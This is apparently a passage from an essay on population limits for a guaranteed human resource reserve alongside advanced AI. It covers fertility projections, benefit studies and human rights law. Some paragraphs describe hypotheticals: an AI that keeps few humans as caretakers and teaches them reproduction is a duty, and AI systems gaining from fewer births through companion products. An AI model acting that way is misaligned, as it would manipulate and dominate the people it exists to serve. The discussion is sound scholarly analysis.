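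Women would bear most of the burden even without force. An authority that looks for unlicensed births finds mothers, while a father can often stay unknown unless someone tests him. Boulding wanted to give certificates to women only, because he thought only their fertility matters for population growth. Women would then own the asset, but they would also be the ones who broke the law by having an unlicensed child. A limit could also lead parents who prefer sons to choose the sex of their child. Conly blames sexism for this, and points out that India has an unnatural ratio of boys to girls even without a limit. But a couple who want a son and may have only one child cannot try again, so a limit gives them more reason to choose the sex.

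Rieder's other objection is that a one-child law may be unnecessary. China's policy was far harsher than anything Conly would support, yet he notes that it lowered fertility only to 1.6 children per couple, and that many European countries reached that level or a lower one without such a law. He would first try education, family planning, persuasion and financial incentives. Conly would also prefer these, so they differ mainly on how likely a law is to be needed.

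An enforcer far stronger than the people it limits raises a different worry. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that a far more capable AI keeps some humans alive as caretakers, who could repair its machines after a disaster such as a solar flare. It would keep as few as possible, because each extra person uses resources and a small group is easier to watch and less able to resist. It might grant permission to have children by lottery or as a reward for loyal service, and raise people to see reproduction as a responsibility instead of a right. The writer thinks the scenario unlikely and supports it only by argument. But Conly also wants schools to teach that nobody has a right to a large family, and people inside a reserve might struggle to tell whether such lessons were for their own good or their keeper's.

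Robin Hanson objects to strong limits on the reproduction of anything. In a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world's dominant culture faces too little competition and is drifting into habits that will not sustain it. He expects small, insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have long doubled every two decades, to eclipse it within a few centuries if nothing big changes. Digital minds that multiplied freely could stop the drift, because badly adapted cultures among them would lose out to better adapted ones. He complains that people who want strong limits would prevent this selection and "somehow expect governments to manage this well". He also thinks that keeping digital minds under tight control looks a lot like slavery.

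Hanson agrees with supporters of population limits that universal abundance depends on them, but he would give up the abundance. His objection is strongest against equal quotas that nobody may sell, since no group could then have more children than another. Boulding's market in permits would leave some competition, because a community that valued children highly could buy more. Selection does not necessarily favour what people value, however. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. A commenter under Hanson's post asks why a perfectly adapted culture would leave weaker beings with resources it could take. Hanson finds the fear that digital minds would exterminate humans inexplicable, but he gives little reason in the post to expect them to respect a human reserve.

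### Six tests for a population limit

Both sides' arguments suggest conditions that a limit would have to meet:

- Need: without the limit, births would cost someone a decent life, and not just part of a fortune.
- Consent: the people under the limit agree to it, could have refused, and have not had their wishes shaped to make them agree.
- Reciprocity: whoever asks for the limit accepts the same rule wherever the same reason applies to them.
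- Least intrusive means: no milder measure would work, and nobody uses force on anyone's body.
- Control over enforcement: the people under the limit can inspect the enforcers and stop them.
- Revisability: they can loosen or end the limit when the reason for it has passed.

A population limit proposed by AI systems would usually fail the test of need or the test of least intrusive means. If humanity's reserve is a fixed total, population growth takes nothing from those who hold the other resources, so they do not need a limit. If the reserve grows with each additional person, they do lose resources, but they can cap the reserve without interfering in anyone's reproduction. A cap still hurts children if the population outgrows it. The other holders would have a serious case for a limit only if people in the reserve were near subsistence and supporting more of them would ruin others. If humanity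 starts with a tiny share and grows at 1 per cent a year, that is centuries away. AI systems might instead propose a limit for humanity's own good, because they foresee that growth will shrink each person's share. In that case they could explain the problem, supply contraception, and leave the decision to humans.

Consent would be hard to establish, because people who live on a grant from the other party can hardly refuse its terms. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. They have in mind digital minds that humans design to be compliant, but the warning applies equally to human children whom AI systems teach. Reciprocity would require the AI systems to limit the growth of their own claims and not only their numbers, since a digital mind can take over more hardware without copying itself.

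Bostrom and Shulman's idea of a "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement, might give humans some control over enforcement. The two sides could build it together so that both understood it. This fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other, which is likely when one side is far more capable. Alternatively, the weaker side could design the bot and the stronger side inspect it, provided that humans could build one that was good enough. Bostrom and Shulman expect coercion to become easy, and more attractive, once one society has overwhelming military dominance, so humans would need a share of control over any enforcing force before then.

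A limit that humans set for themselves is more reciprocal, because the people who vote for it also live under it. It resembles the coercion by mutual agreement that Hardin recommended. But men could vote for a rule whose burdens fall on women, and people who have finished having children could vote for one that binds only the young. Humans would also lose control of enforcement if they handed it to AI systems they could not inspect.

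Humans have reasons to keep a population limit open to revision. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them, and later generations may dispute a limit they did not choose. But if humans can repeal the limit at any time, the other holders have little assurance that human claims will stop growing. A ceiling on the reserve can give them that assurance while leaving decisions about births to humans.

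Even a limit that humans set for themselves is justified only if it is needed. Conly proposed her one-child rule in response to a growing population. If fertility settled well below two children per woman, the population would shrink, and a limit would restrict the few people who wanted large families without protecting anyone.

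## Whether human numbers would keep growing

Conly had in mind a projection of 11.2 billion people in 2100. The United Nations has since lowered that figure by about a billion, and many demographers now expect the population to peak this century and then shrink. If it keeps shrinking, births will never exhaust a fixed reserve, and there will be little need for ceilings, bonds or permits.

### The projected peak

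The UN's 2024 projections show the world's population peaking at 10.29 billion in 2084. Growth of 1 per cent a year would give 14.8 billion by then. In the UN's low variant, which assumes fewer births, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), expected a new UN revision in July 2026, but a month later the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick were still comparing their results with the 2024 edition.

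Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the low variant is closer to the truth. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate that, at 2026 birth rates, women would have at most 2.19 children each, compared with the UN's figure of 2.23. They put global replacement fertility at 2.20, slightly above the usual 2.1, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They admit that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is within measurement error and care more about the direction of the trend. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056.

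The UN has repeatedly lowered its population projections for 2100, which gives some support to the view that the population will be smaller than the UN projects. China's population is already 9.6 million below the 2024 projection, according to Wood Mackenzie.

Low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) cites a UN count in which 131 of 237 countries and areas have fertility below 2.1. They hold about 68 per cent of the world's people. The table below uses Qazinform figures for 2025 and, for 2023, World Bank figures listed in Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026). The last column gives the approximate size of the next generation if the rate persisted and nobody migrated.

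| Country | Children per woman | Next generation, relative to this one |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand (2025) | 0.87 | 41% |
| China (2023) | 1.0 | 48% |
| Colombia (2025) | 1.01 | 48% |
| Japan (2023) | 1.2 | 57% |
| Iran (2025) | 1.35 | 64% |
| Mexico (2025) | 1.51 | 72% |
| India (2023) | 2.0 | 95% |
| Nigeria (2023) | 4.5 | roughly double |

World population will keep rising for a while because it is still young, and some countries will grow for much longer than others. According to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, the UN expects 126 countries to grow until at least 2054, and the populations of Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to double between 2024 and 2054. If each country held its own portion of a reserve, each Nigerian's share could halve while each Thai's share grew.

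If all of humanity shared a fixed total of resources, the average share per person would fall modestly, by about 20 per cent at the population peak the UN projects. In the low variant, each person would have 8 per cent less than today in 2053 and 17 per cent more than today by 2100.

A shrinking population also changes who benefits from each rule. Suppose 100 people hold 1,000 units and their number falls to 50. Under a fixed total, each person then has 20 units. Under a per-head share, each person still has 10, the reserve falls to 500, and the other 500 go to whoever holds the rest of the resources. So humans who expect their numbers to fall have a selfish reason to ask for a fixed total, and AI systems that expect the same have a selfish reason to offer a per-head share. The best rule for humanity may be a per-head share with a total that can rise with births but not fall below its starting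 size.

### Whether low fertility would last

The best-known case that the decline would continue is *After the Spike*, by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso. They argue that depopulation would threaten living standards, progress and equality, and would not solve environmental problems. They want societies to stabilise their numbers by making parenthood easier to combine with the rest of life. In their main scenario, according to a review quoted on the blog The Dangerous Economist (2025), world fertility falls to the American rate of 1.6 children per woman. The population would reach 10.2 billion in 2080 and then decline without stabilising by itself. At 1.6, each generation is about three quarters the size of the one before, so the population eventually halves every 75 to 80 years.

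Their more recent article extends the calculation. *Immer weniger Babies*, by asator, reproduces a rough projection from it in which annual births fall from 146 million in 2012 to 16 million by 2300.

Whether human numbers keep growing depends on whether fertility recovers, and some past recoveries were temporary. In the data behind *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), 55 countries and territories had fertility below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from timing. When women start having children later, annual births drop during the shift, even if each woman ends up with as many children as before. The annual rate recovers once the age at which women have children stops rising.

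To remove this effect, Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, count the children that women born in the same years have over their whole lives. Where this number has fallen low, it has not recovered. This is the strongest evidence for lasting decline, though it covers only a few decades of very low fertility and a reserve might have to last for centuries. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, include scenarios in which fertility returns to replacement. The population would then level off at whatever size it had reached, so a century's delay in the recovery could more than halve it.

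Nobody has a settled explanation for the fall in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split each country's fertility since 1950 into a part shared by 236 countries and a trend of its own. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes their result that the shared part peaked in 1978, that 219 of the separate trends are negative and that none is levelling off. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in behaviour can lower fertility sharply because people have children in whole numbers. If half of all women have one child fewer, fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3. They add that nothing in an economy pushes it back to 2.1.

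### The descendants of large families

Natural selection might raise fertility again. In 2019, the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that world population is unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future, because people from large families tend to have large families themselves. The UN assumes that fertility in countries with low birth rates moves toward a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with a model in which fertility is partly heritable, so it rises as the children of large families make up more of the population.

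In a simplified model, couples have 1.6 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Large families contribute more children, so the average child grows up in a family of 1.6 + 1.2²/1.6 = 2.5 children. If children inherit a fraction h of the difference between their parents' family size and the average, the next generation averages 1.6 + 0.9h children per couple.

Estimates of the genetic part of h differ widely. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review of studies, gives a range from zero to just over 40 per cent, and *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites one estimate of about 15 per cent. If everything else stayed the same, fertility would pass 2.1 after two generations at 40 per cent, after five at 15 per cent, and never at zero. Upbringing could add to the effect, since children also learn from their parents.

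But everything else has not stayed the same. Selection in this example raises fertility by between 0.14 and 0.36 children in the first generation, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the average country has been losing about 0.062 children per woman every year, or nearly 1.9 in thirty years. Selection is therefore much too weak to stop a decline like the recent one, though it could matter once fertility is low and the other causes have stopped pushing it down. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias calls selection the key challenge for anyone who predicts a permanent decline, since culture would have to keep counteracting an effect that builds up over time.

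Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues reply in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that culture has done this so far. They object that in Collins and Page's model each generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's. The model therefore implies that fertility in countries with low birth rates should always have been rising, but it mostly fell over the past half-century. They also show that high-fertility groups have been having fewer children. In surveys of 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30 in all but two. In India, the same was true in all 16 groups they formed by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, both religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent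 fewer children over their lives than those born in the 1940s.

Their other argument concerns children who leave. Suppose there are two types of women. High-fertility women have F daughters each, where F is above 1, and a fraction p of those daughters grow up to be high-fertility too. Low-fertility women have fewer than one daughter each, and all their daughters are like them. The high-fertility group then multiplies by p × F every generation, and the whole population eventually shrinks if

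p × F < 1

This means that a group with n surviving children per couple has to keep at least 2/n of them.

| Surviving children per couple | Share who must keep the high-fertility way of life |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 83% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 33% |

Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which some daughters of low-fertility women also become high-fertility. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom become high-fertility themselves, while low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. Parents' and children's family sizes are strongly correlated, yet the population shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation. It would grow if 82 per cent of high-fertility women's daughters became high-fertility instead of 80. The example shows only that it is possible for large families not to take over.

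The Amish, a traditionalist Christian group in North America, easily satisfy the growth condition. They numbered roughly 5,000 in 1900 and around 400,000 by the mid-2020s, doubling about every twenty years. Couples commonly have about six children, and about 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. Those figures give a p × F of about 2.5, and a value of 1 would be enough to keep the group from shrinking.

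Suppose the rest of humanity, starting from 8.2 billion, halved every 76 years while the Amish kept doubling every 20. The total would reach a low of under two billion after about 200 years, then return to today's size less than 300 years from now. A reserve for 100 billion people would last about 360 years, compared with about 250 if the whole population grew at 1 per cent a year, so two centuries of decline would delay the problem by only about a century.

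There are good reasons to doubt that the Amish could keep this up. They buy land from other people, sell to them and use their hospitals, which would be hard if they were most of the American population rather than one person in 800. Farmland near their settlements is scarce, and many have moved into workshops and building trades. But the argument requires only one group, anywhere, that combines large families with high retention for long enough, and there are many groups. It therefore seems unwise to design a reserve on the assumption that human numbers will shrink forever, even though they may well shrink for the next century or two.

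### What advanced AI might change

Projections based on today's societies may fail in a world where AI systems do most of the work. In their conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reposts in *New Paper*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies sustaining 1.8. They add that AI could change all of this. The possible effects below are speculation, and some would offset each other.

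They conjecture that birth rates are low because society is built around large organisations and formal credentials, so that long education and demanding careers compete with children. If this is right, an end to paid work would remove part of the cause, since people who did not need a career would give up less by having a third child. Parents would still give up free time, though, and leisure might be far more attractive in a rich world than it is now. People would also not need children to support them financially in old age.

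Machines that cooked, cleaned and watched a baby at night would make raising children less tiring. This would probably do more to help parents who already want another child than to persuade people who want none. Parents might also expect more of themselves, and spend the time they saved on the children they have instead of having more.

Medicine that extended fertility by decades would let people who start late have the children they now miss. It could also slow population growth if people had children later, because growth depends on the time between generations as well as on family size. With three surviving children per couple, a population eventually grows by about 1.35 per cent a year if parents are 30 on average, but by about 0.7 per cent if they are 60.

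Artificial wombs would remove the physical burden of pregnancy and the limit on how many children a woman can bear. Most couples stop far short of that limit, so the effect on average fertility could be small. But the largest families could become far larger, and they matter most to population growth in the long run. A movement that wanted a hundred children per couple could have them if it also had machines to raise them, and it would need to retain only 2 per cent of those children to maintain its numbers.

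AI companions might instead reduce births by replacing partners for some people. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that smartphones, which reduce the time people spend together in person, have sped up the fall in fertility more than they have caused it. If companions had a similar effect, births would fall mainly among people who used them. Groups that rejected them, as the Amish reject many technologies, would make up a larger share of later generations.

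Whoever supplied the companions might also gain from fewer births. If the reserve grows by one share per person, each child who is never born leaves one more share for companies and AI systems that hold resources outside it. They would therefore gain from any product that kept people from starting families, whether or not they intended that result. Fixing the total size of the reserve removes this incentive.

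Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, build a model in which human population growth depends directly on how AI systems behave. Some AI systems in the model spend part of their resources helping humans, while the rest spend everything on copying themselves. The first group benefits the human population and the second harms it, and both effects grow as AI systems become more numerous relative to humans. Humans repair AI systems after failures. If they favour the helpful ones, natural selection among AI systems can preserve some helpfulness, because helping humans works as insurance against failure.

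Lo and Zhao find that this amount may still be too little to keep the human population from declining. If AI systems can grow without human support, the decline reinforces itself, because fewer humans can do fewer repairs and AI systems then gain less by helping them. If AI systems cannot recover without humans, a falling human population weakens the AI systems too, and under the model's assumptions they cannot drive that population to zero.

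The model is useful as a warning that AI systems could determine human numbers by their conduct, without anybody setting a population limit. It is a poor guide to family size because it links population growth to benefits for humans, whereas families have mostly become smaller over the past century as people became richer and healthier.

### When a copy counts as a human

These projections count only biological humans. If the reserve also covers uploads (copies of human brains that run on computers), birth rates no longer matter. Robin Hanson argued in his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* that even if most uploads refused to be copied, copies of the few who agreed would soon outnumber the rest.

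Arenberg and colleagues' reply to Collins and Page does not work for uploads that copy themselves. Their argument depends on children growing up to live differently from their parents, but a copy starts with all of the original's memories and wishes, including the wish to be copied. In their terms, p is close to 1, and a generation can take days instead of decades. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,200 people out of 8.2 billion, became an upload that doubled its numbers every year. After 20 years, there would be about as many uploads as there are people today.

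The definition of "human" in a guarantee may therefore matter more than any forecast of fertility. Counting only biological people would exclude a man who uploaded his mind because his body was dying, and who thinks of himself as the same person. But if every upload counted separately, a few thousand enthusiasts could claim nearly everything by copying themselves. A guarantee could instead divide one person's share among that person's copies, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest that copies might share one vote. Copying would then leave the total unchanged. But copies grow apart, and one that had lived separately for fifty years could reasonably object to losing half its income because another had copied itself again.

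## Whether guaranteed provision raises birth rates

Biological humans cannot copy themselves, but guaranteed provision might lead them to have more children. Malthus thought that parish relief did this in England, and Hardin thought the same of welfare states and food aid. If they were right, a more generous reserve would fill up faster. Governments have started and stopped paying families for children often enough for economists to test the claim.

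Here too, a change in timing can look like a change in family size. If a payment leads women to have the same number of children a few years earlier, births rise for a while and then fall back. If every generation replaced itself exactly but had its children at 29 instead of 30, about 3 per cent more people would be alive at any one time, but the population would keep growing only if women had more children.

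### The English Poor Law

Until 1834, English parishes taxed local property to support their poor under a system now called the Old Poor Law. In 1795, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that tied a labourer's minimum income to the price of bread and the size of his family, and many other places followed. Parishes also commonly paid an allowance for each child after the first few. Malthus objected that labourers no longer had any reason to be careful about marrying, "because the parish is bound to provide for all who are born".

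Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, tested whether child allowances raised birth rates in 214 parishes in south-eastern England between 1826 and 1830. The usual allowance was one and a half shillings a week per child, which added about 14 per cent to a farm labourer's yearly income. Some parishes began paying at the third child, others at the fourth or fifth. After adjusting for wages, crowding, housing and infant deaths, Boyer found that birth rates were 25 per cent higher where payment began at the third child than where parishes paid no allowance, and 17 per cent higher where it began at the fourth. He estimated that allowances raised England's birth rate by 14.2 per cent in 1824 and by 8.7 per cent in 1832, when fewer parishes paid them.

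There are several reasons to doubt the size of these effects. Parishes that began paying at the fifth child also had birth rates 17 per cent higher, although their allowance was worth much less. If births came two and a half years apart and the parish counted only children under ten, a family with five children got nothing. Boyer suggests that these parishes may have used a higher age limit, or that parents may have spaced births more closely, but he had no data to check either. The 1831 census did not record ages, so he had to count births per 100 families, and a parish with many young wives would look more fertile than it was. The effects are only about half as large in a simpler version of his calculation, which does not correct for miscounted births.

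Boyer also checked whether high birth rates had led parishes to adopt allowances, instead of the other way round, and found no sign of it. He was answering the historian James Huzel, who had compared parishes in Kent and found lower birth rates where parishes paid allowances. Huzel had also looked at 22 parishes that abolished allowances and found that births and marriages rose afterwards in most of them. Boyer replied that these parishes may have stopped paying because wages had risen, which would also have encouraged marriage.

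Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, used the ages, sexes and marital statuses recorded in the 1851 census to compare marriage patterns in the farming counties that had widely adopted the Speenhamland system with patterns elsewhere. They concluded that Malthus was mistaken. The census came 17 years after Parliament reformed the system, so only the older people in it had married under the old rules, and counties are much coarser units than parishes. But any effect should show up in marriage patterns. Boyer himself cites research showing that birth rates within marriage barely changed between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, so allowances would have had to raise births mainly by making people marry younger.

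Page and Clark, in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, compared places with different relief rules before the reform and found no evidence of the social costs that economists of the time blamed on relief. For the period before 1782, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2009), in *The Old Poor Law*, review historians who think relief had the opposite effect. Richard Smith, for example, links relief to fewer births within marriage and argues that parish support in old age let young people move away without abandoning their parents. This fits Murdoch and Oaten's view that security leads people to have smaller families.

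This evidence makes a modest rise in births plausible in the parishes that paid most, but it does not support Malthus's view that relief drove population growth on its own. The effect of the cuts on mortality is clearer. In *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales*, Green, Mesevage and colleagues (2026) estimate that the cuts after 1834 raised death rates among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent and lowered rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4 per cent.

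### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from the earnings of a fund the state built up from oil royalties. Everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year qualifies, including children. The payment has ranged from about $300 to more than $2,000 a person, and a family of four received $6,808 in 2024. The fund does not grow when a baby is born, so it resembles a fixed total. But parents face the same incentive as under a per-head share, because each child brings the household another payment.

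Singh and colleagues knew of only two American evaluations of whether unconditional income for a large population affects births, and both were about Alaska. *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* (Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, 2020) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. It found that the dividend increased births and shortened the gaps between them, particularly among women aged 20 to 44. A later version of the study estimated the rise at about 13 per cent between 1982 and 1988. In the other evaluation, described in Jilani's *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?*, the sociologists Cowan and Douds found that the payments raised the birth rate once they reached a certain size.

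Neither result shows how many of the births were extra. Luo and Zhou (2026) tried to find out in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, using survey data from 1976 to 2025. They grouped women by year of birth and by age, compared each group in Alaska with women of the same age in other states, and split the differences into two parts. The first part depends on age and adds up to zero over a woman's life, so it measures births that moved earlier or later. The second depends on her year of birth and measures the change in her total number of children.

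Much of the early rise in births came from women having children sooner, as women in their early twenties became more likely to have a baby and women in their mid-thirties less likely. The first women to receive the dividend had on average about 0.1 more children over their lives, or roughly 5 per cent more if they would otherwise have had two. The effect was largest for women born in the late 1960s, who were young adults when the payments began. For women now entering their childbearing years, the projected effect is close to zero.

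Alaska's dividend provides the most relevant evidence for a reserve, because it covers more than forty years of equal payments to a whole population, and the effect faded instead of growing. The evidence is also fragile. Luo and Zhou had only six years of data from before the dividend, when workers were moving to Alaska to build the oil pipeline. Their two-part model explains a little under half of the variation between groups, and its prediction for younger women assumes that the dividend shifts the timing of births in the same way for every generation.

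### Payments for each birth

Some governments have paid parents directly for having a child. Between 1988 and 1997, the Canadian province of Quebec paid families up to C$8,000 for a birth, with the largest payments for third and later children. The economist Kevin Milligan estimated that the payments raised births by 12 per cent among eligible families, and by 25 per cent among those who qualified for the maximum. Luo and Zhou regard his work and similar studies as credible evidence of short-run effects, but point out that such studies generally cannot separate additional births from births that parents would otherwise have had later.

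Spain's baby bonus shows the effect on timing more clearly, because the government both introduced and cancelled it. Parents received €2,500 for each birth from 2007 until the end of 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová followed monthly birth rates in Spain's 50 provinces and found a rise of about 3 per cent after the bonus began. Births rose by another 4 per cent just before it ended, then dropped by 6 per cent. Some parents evidently hurried to have children before the deadline, which accounts for part of the final drop.

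### Withholding support from later children

If payments cause births, withholding them should prevent some. From the early 1990s, many American states adopted "family caps", which denied extra cash assistance to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Kearney (2004), in *Is There an Effect of Incremental Welfare Benefits on Fertility Behavior?*, estimated the caps' effect using the different times at which states introduced them. In birth records for women aged 15 to 34 from 1989 to 1998, she found no reduction in births and could rule out a fall of more than 1 per cent. Among some groups of unmarried women, including those who had not finished high school, second and later births seemed to rise about a year after a cap began, the opposite of what the incentive would predict.

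*Family Cap Provisions and Changes in Births and Abortions* compares women at high risk of needing welfare who already had a child with similar women who had none. In states with a family cap, births fell more among the mothers, and abortions rose more. But the same thing happened in states that reformed welfare without a cap, so something else in the reforms, or in those years, was probably responsible. Donovan's *Does the Family Cap Influence Birthrates?* reports that evaluations in New Jersey and Arkansas also found no effect on births, and that New Jersey officials then insisted that reducing births had never been the aim. The New Jersey evaluation did report significantly more abortions, according to Scholars Strategy Network (2018).

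The American caps withheld little money. In 1990, the extra payment for another child ranged from $24 to $134 a month, depending on the state. Britain's two-child limit withheld more, about £3,000 a year in means-tested benefits for each third or later child born from 6 April 2017. In *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?*, Reader, Portes and Patrick (2022) compared births before and after that date, between poorer and better-off families, and between third or later children and earlier ones. Combining the three comparisons helps separate the limit's effect from the general decline in births.

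A study of the UK's two-child limit on means-tested benefits found some evidence of a small fall in third and later births among low-income families, much smaller than earlier studies of benefit increases suggested. Some parents may not have known about the limit, and others may have had little control over the timing or number of their children. In a Cato Institute brief on the version of the study published in 2025, the researchers go further and say the policy failed to affect decisions about having children. The loss of income was much easier to find. Child Poverty Action Group's *Has the two-child limit affected how many children families have?* reports that the limit affected around 400,000 families with 1.4 million children.

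### From a rise in births to a growth rate

Suppose that a guarantee permanently raises the number of children per woman by 25 per cent, Boyer's largest estimate, in a population that would otherwise exactly replace itself. Each generation is then 1.25 times the size of the one before. With 30 years between generations, the yearly growth rate is

r = ln(1.25) / 30 ≈ 0.0074

or 0.74 per cent. At that rate, the 0.01 per cent reserve would reach its limit of 100 billion people in about 340 years. The table repeats the calculation for smaller effects, and shows what the same rises would do in a population where women have 1.6 children each, the present American rate.

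| Permanent rise in births | Yearly growth, starting from replacement | Time until the reserve fills | Children per woman, starting from 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Alaska, lifetime births) | 0.16% | 1,540 years | 1.68 |
| 8.7% (England, 1832) | 0.28% | 900 years | 1.74 |
| 13% (Alaska, 1982 to 1988) | 0.41% | 610 years | 1.81 |
| 25% (parishes that paid from the third child) | 0.74% | 340 years | 2.00 |

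The third row overstates the danger, since many of the Alaskan births would have happened later anyway. Even with the largest effect in the table, a population with 1.6 children per woman would still shrink, because births would have to rise by 31 per cent to reach 2.1. Where women average only one child, as in China, births would have to more than double.

Effects of this size therefore matter most where fertility is already near or above replacement. If a population were already growing at 1 per cent a year, a permanent 25 per cent rise in fertility would shorten the life of the same reserve from 250 years to about 145. Families were commonly large in only one of the cases here, the Poor Law, and none of the modern studies covers a country such as Nigeria. If Murdoch and Oaten are right, a guarantee there might even lower birth rates.

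### What changes when provision is permanent and generous

None of these payments, except perhaps the English allowances, came close to covering what parents spend on a child. A per-head share could far exceed that. If everyone receives 10 units and a child needs 4, each birth brings the household 6 extra units. Nobody has measured how many children people would have on those terms, and results from payments that cover only a fraction of a child's cost are a poor guide. The managers of a reserve could remove most of this incentive, without reducing the child's share, by paying parents what the child needs and holding the rest until the child grows up.

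Greater abundance might also weaken the financial incentive to have children. A couple with 400,000 stars each has no use for a child's share, so they would presumably have children only because they wanted them. If so, the incentive would be strongest in a reserve where people were comfortable but not rich, which is also where dilution would do more harm.

Most Alaskans still have to earn a living, so the dividend can't show how family size would change if paid work ended. The other studies have the same limitation, because they compare people with somewhat more or less money in the same kind of economy.

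The studies also measure averages over a generation or two at most. An average rise of 0.1 children could mean that every woman was slightly more likely to have another baby, or that one woman in twenty had two more. The second possibility is more worrying for a reserve, since children from large families may go on to have large families themselves. If one woman in a thousand used the guarantee to have eight children instead of two, the average would rise by only 0.006, too little to detect in any of these studies.

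## What the right to found a family does and does not include

When governments cut support for later children, some parents went to court, arguing that the cuts violated their right to found a family. Most of the main human rights treaties include such a right, but it can be interpreted in different ways. It might be a freedom from interference, meaning that nobody may stop a couple from having a child or force them to have one. It might include access to the means of having or avoiding children, such as fertility treatment and contraception. Or it might include resources for each child, which a per-head share would provide.

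### The texts

Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives men and women of full age the right "to marry and to found a family". The wording, reprinted in the United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (2026), rules out limits based on race, nationality or religion but does not mention the number of children. A government that limited every couple to one child could claim to respect the right, and Conly argues that one child satisfies it.

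At a 1968 UN conference in Tehran, representatives of 84 states agreed by consensus that parents have a basic right "to determine freely and responsibly the number and the spacing of their children", according to *International Conference on Human Rights* by UNFPA, the UN's population agency. UNFPA calls this the first such statement in a global agreement.

In a resolution printed in the United Nations' *Final Act of the International Conference on Human Rights* (1968), the delegates observed that rapid population growth in some regions hampered the struggle against hunger and poverty and so impaired human rights. The historian Birke, in *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*, traces this concern to the fears of overpopulation that spread after 1945, and notes that the resolution effectively declared a right to use contraception. The delegates seem to have expected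 that couples with information and a free choice would have fewer children. Seven months later, Hardin published his argument that free choice of family size would ruin everyone. The delegates also recalled that nations are sovereign over their population policies, with "due regard" to each family's free choice of its size, but did not settle what should happen when the two conflict.

The Tehran statements are not binding, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is a treaty, and its article 23 also recognizes the right to found a family. The Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, interpreted the article in General Comment 19 (1990), reprinted in the United Nations' *Compilation of General Comments and General Recommendations* (2004). They wrote that the right implies, in principle, the possibility to procreate, and that family planning policies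 should not be "discriminatory or compulsory". This is one of the clearest statements in human rights law against a legal limit on family size. But the Committee's interpretations carry less force than the treaty, and China, the country with the best-known limit, signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

The treaty also lets a government suspend some rights, including those in article 23, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government may never suspend the ban on torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which the Committee also applies to forced abortion and forced sterilisation. A government facing real collapse might be able to restrict third births for a time, but could not use forced abortion or sterilisation to enforce the restriction. A reserve that will fill in 250 years is not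 such an emergency, so the people running it could not rely on this exception until shortage was close.

Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) protects the right to marry and found a family "according to the national laws governing the exercise of this right". States can therefore regulate the right, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that they may not impair its very essence. The Court seems never to have ruled on a limit on how many children a person may have.

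Article 16(1)(e) of the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW, 1979) gives women and men "the same rights to decide freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart. In 1994, the committee that monitors CEDAW wrote that these decisions must not be "limited by spouse, parent, partner or Government", because the number of children affects a woman's health, education and work. This ruled out reading the article as requiring only equality, which would let a government limit both sexes to two children. *Health*, a collection of UN committees' statements on family planning, includes the committee's earlier view that compulsory sterilisation or abortion infringes the right to decide on the number and spacing of children.

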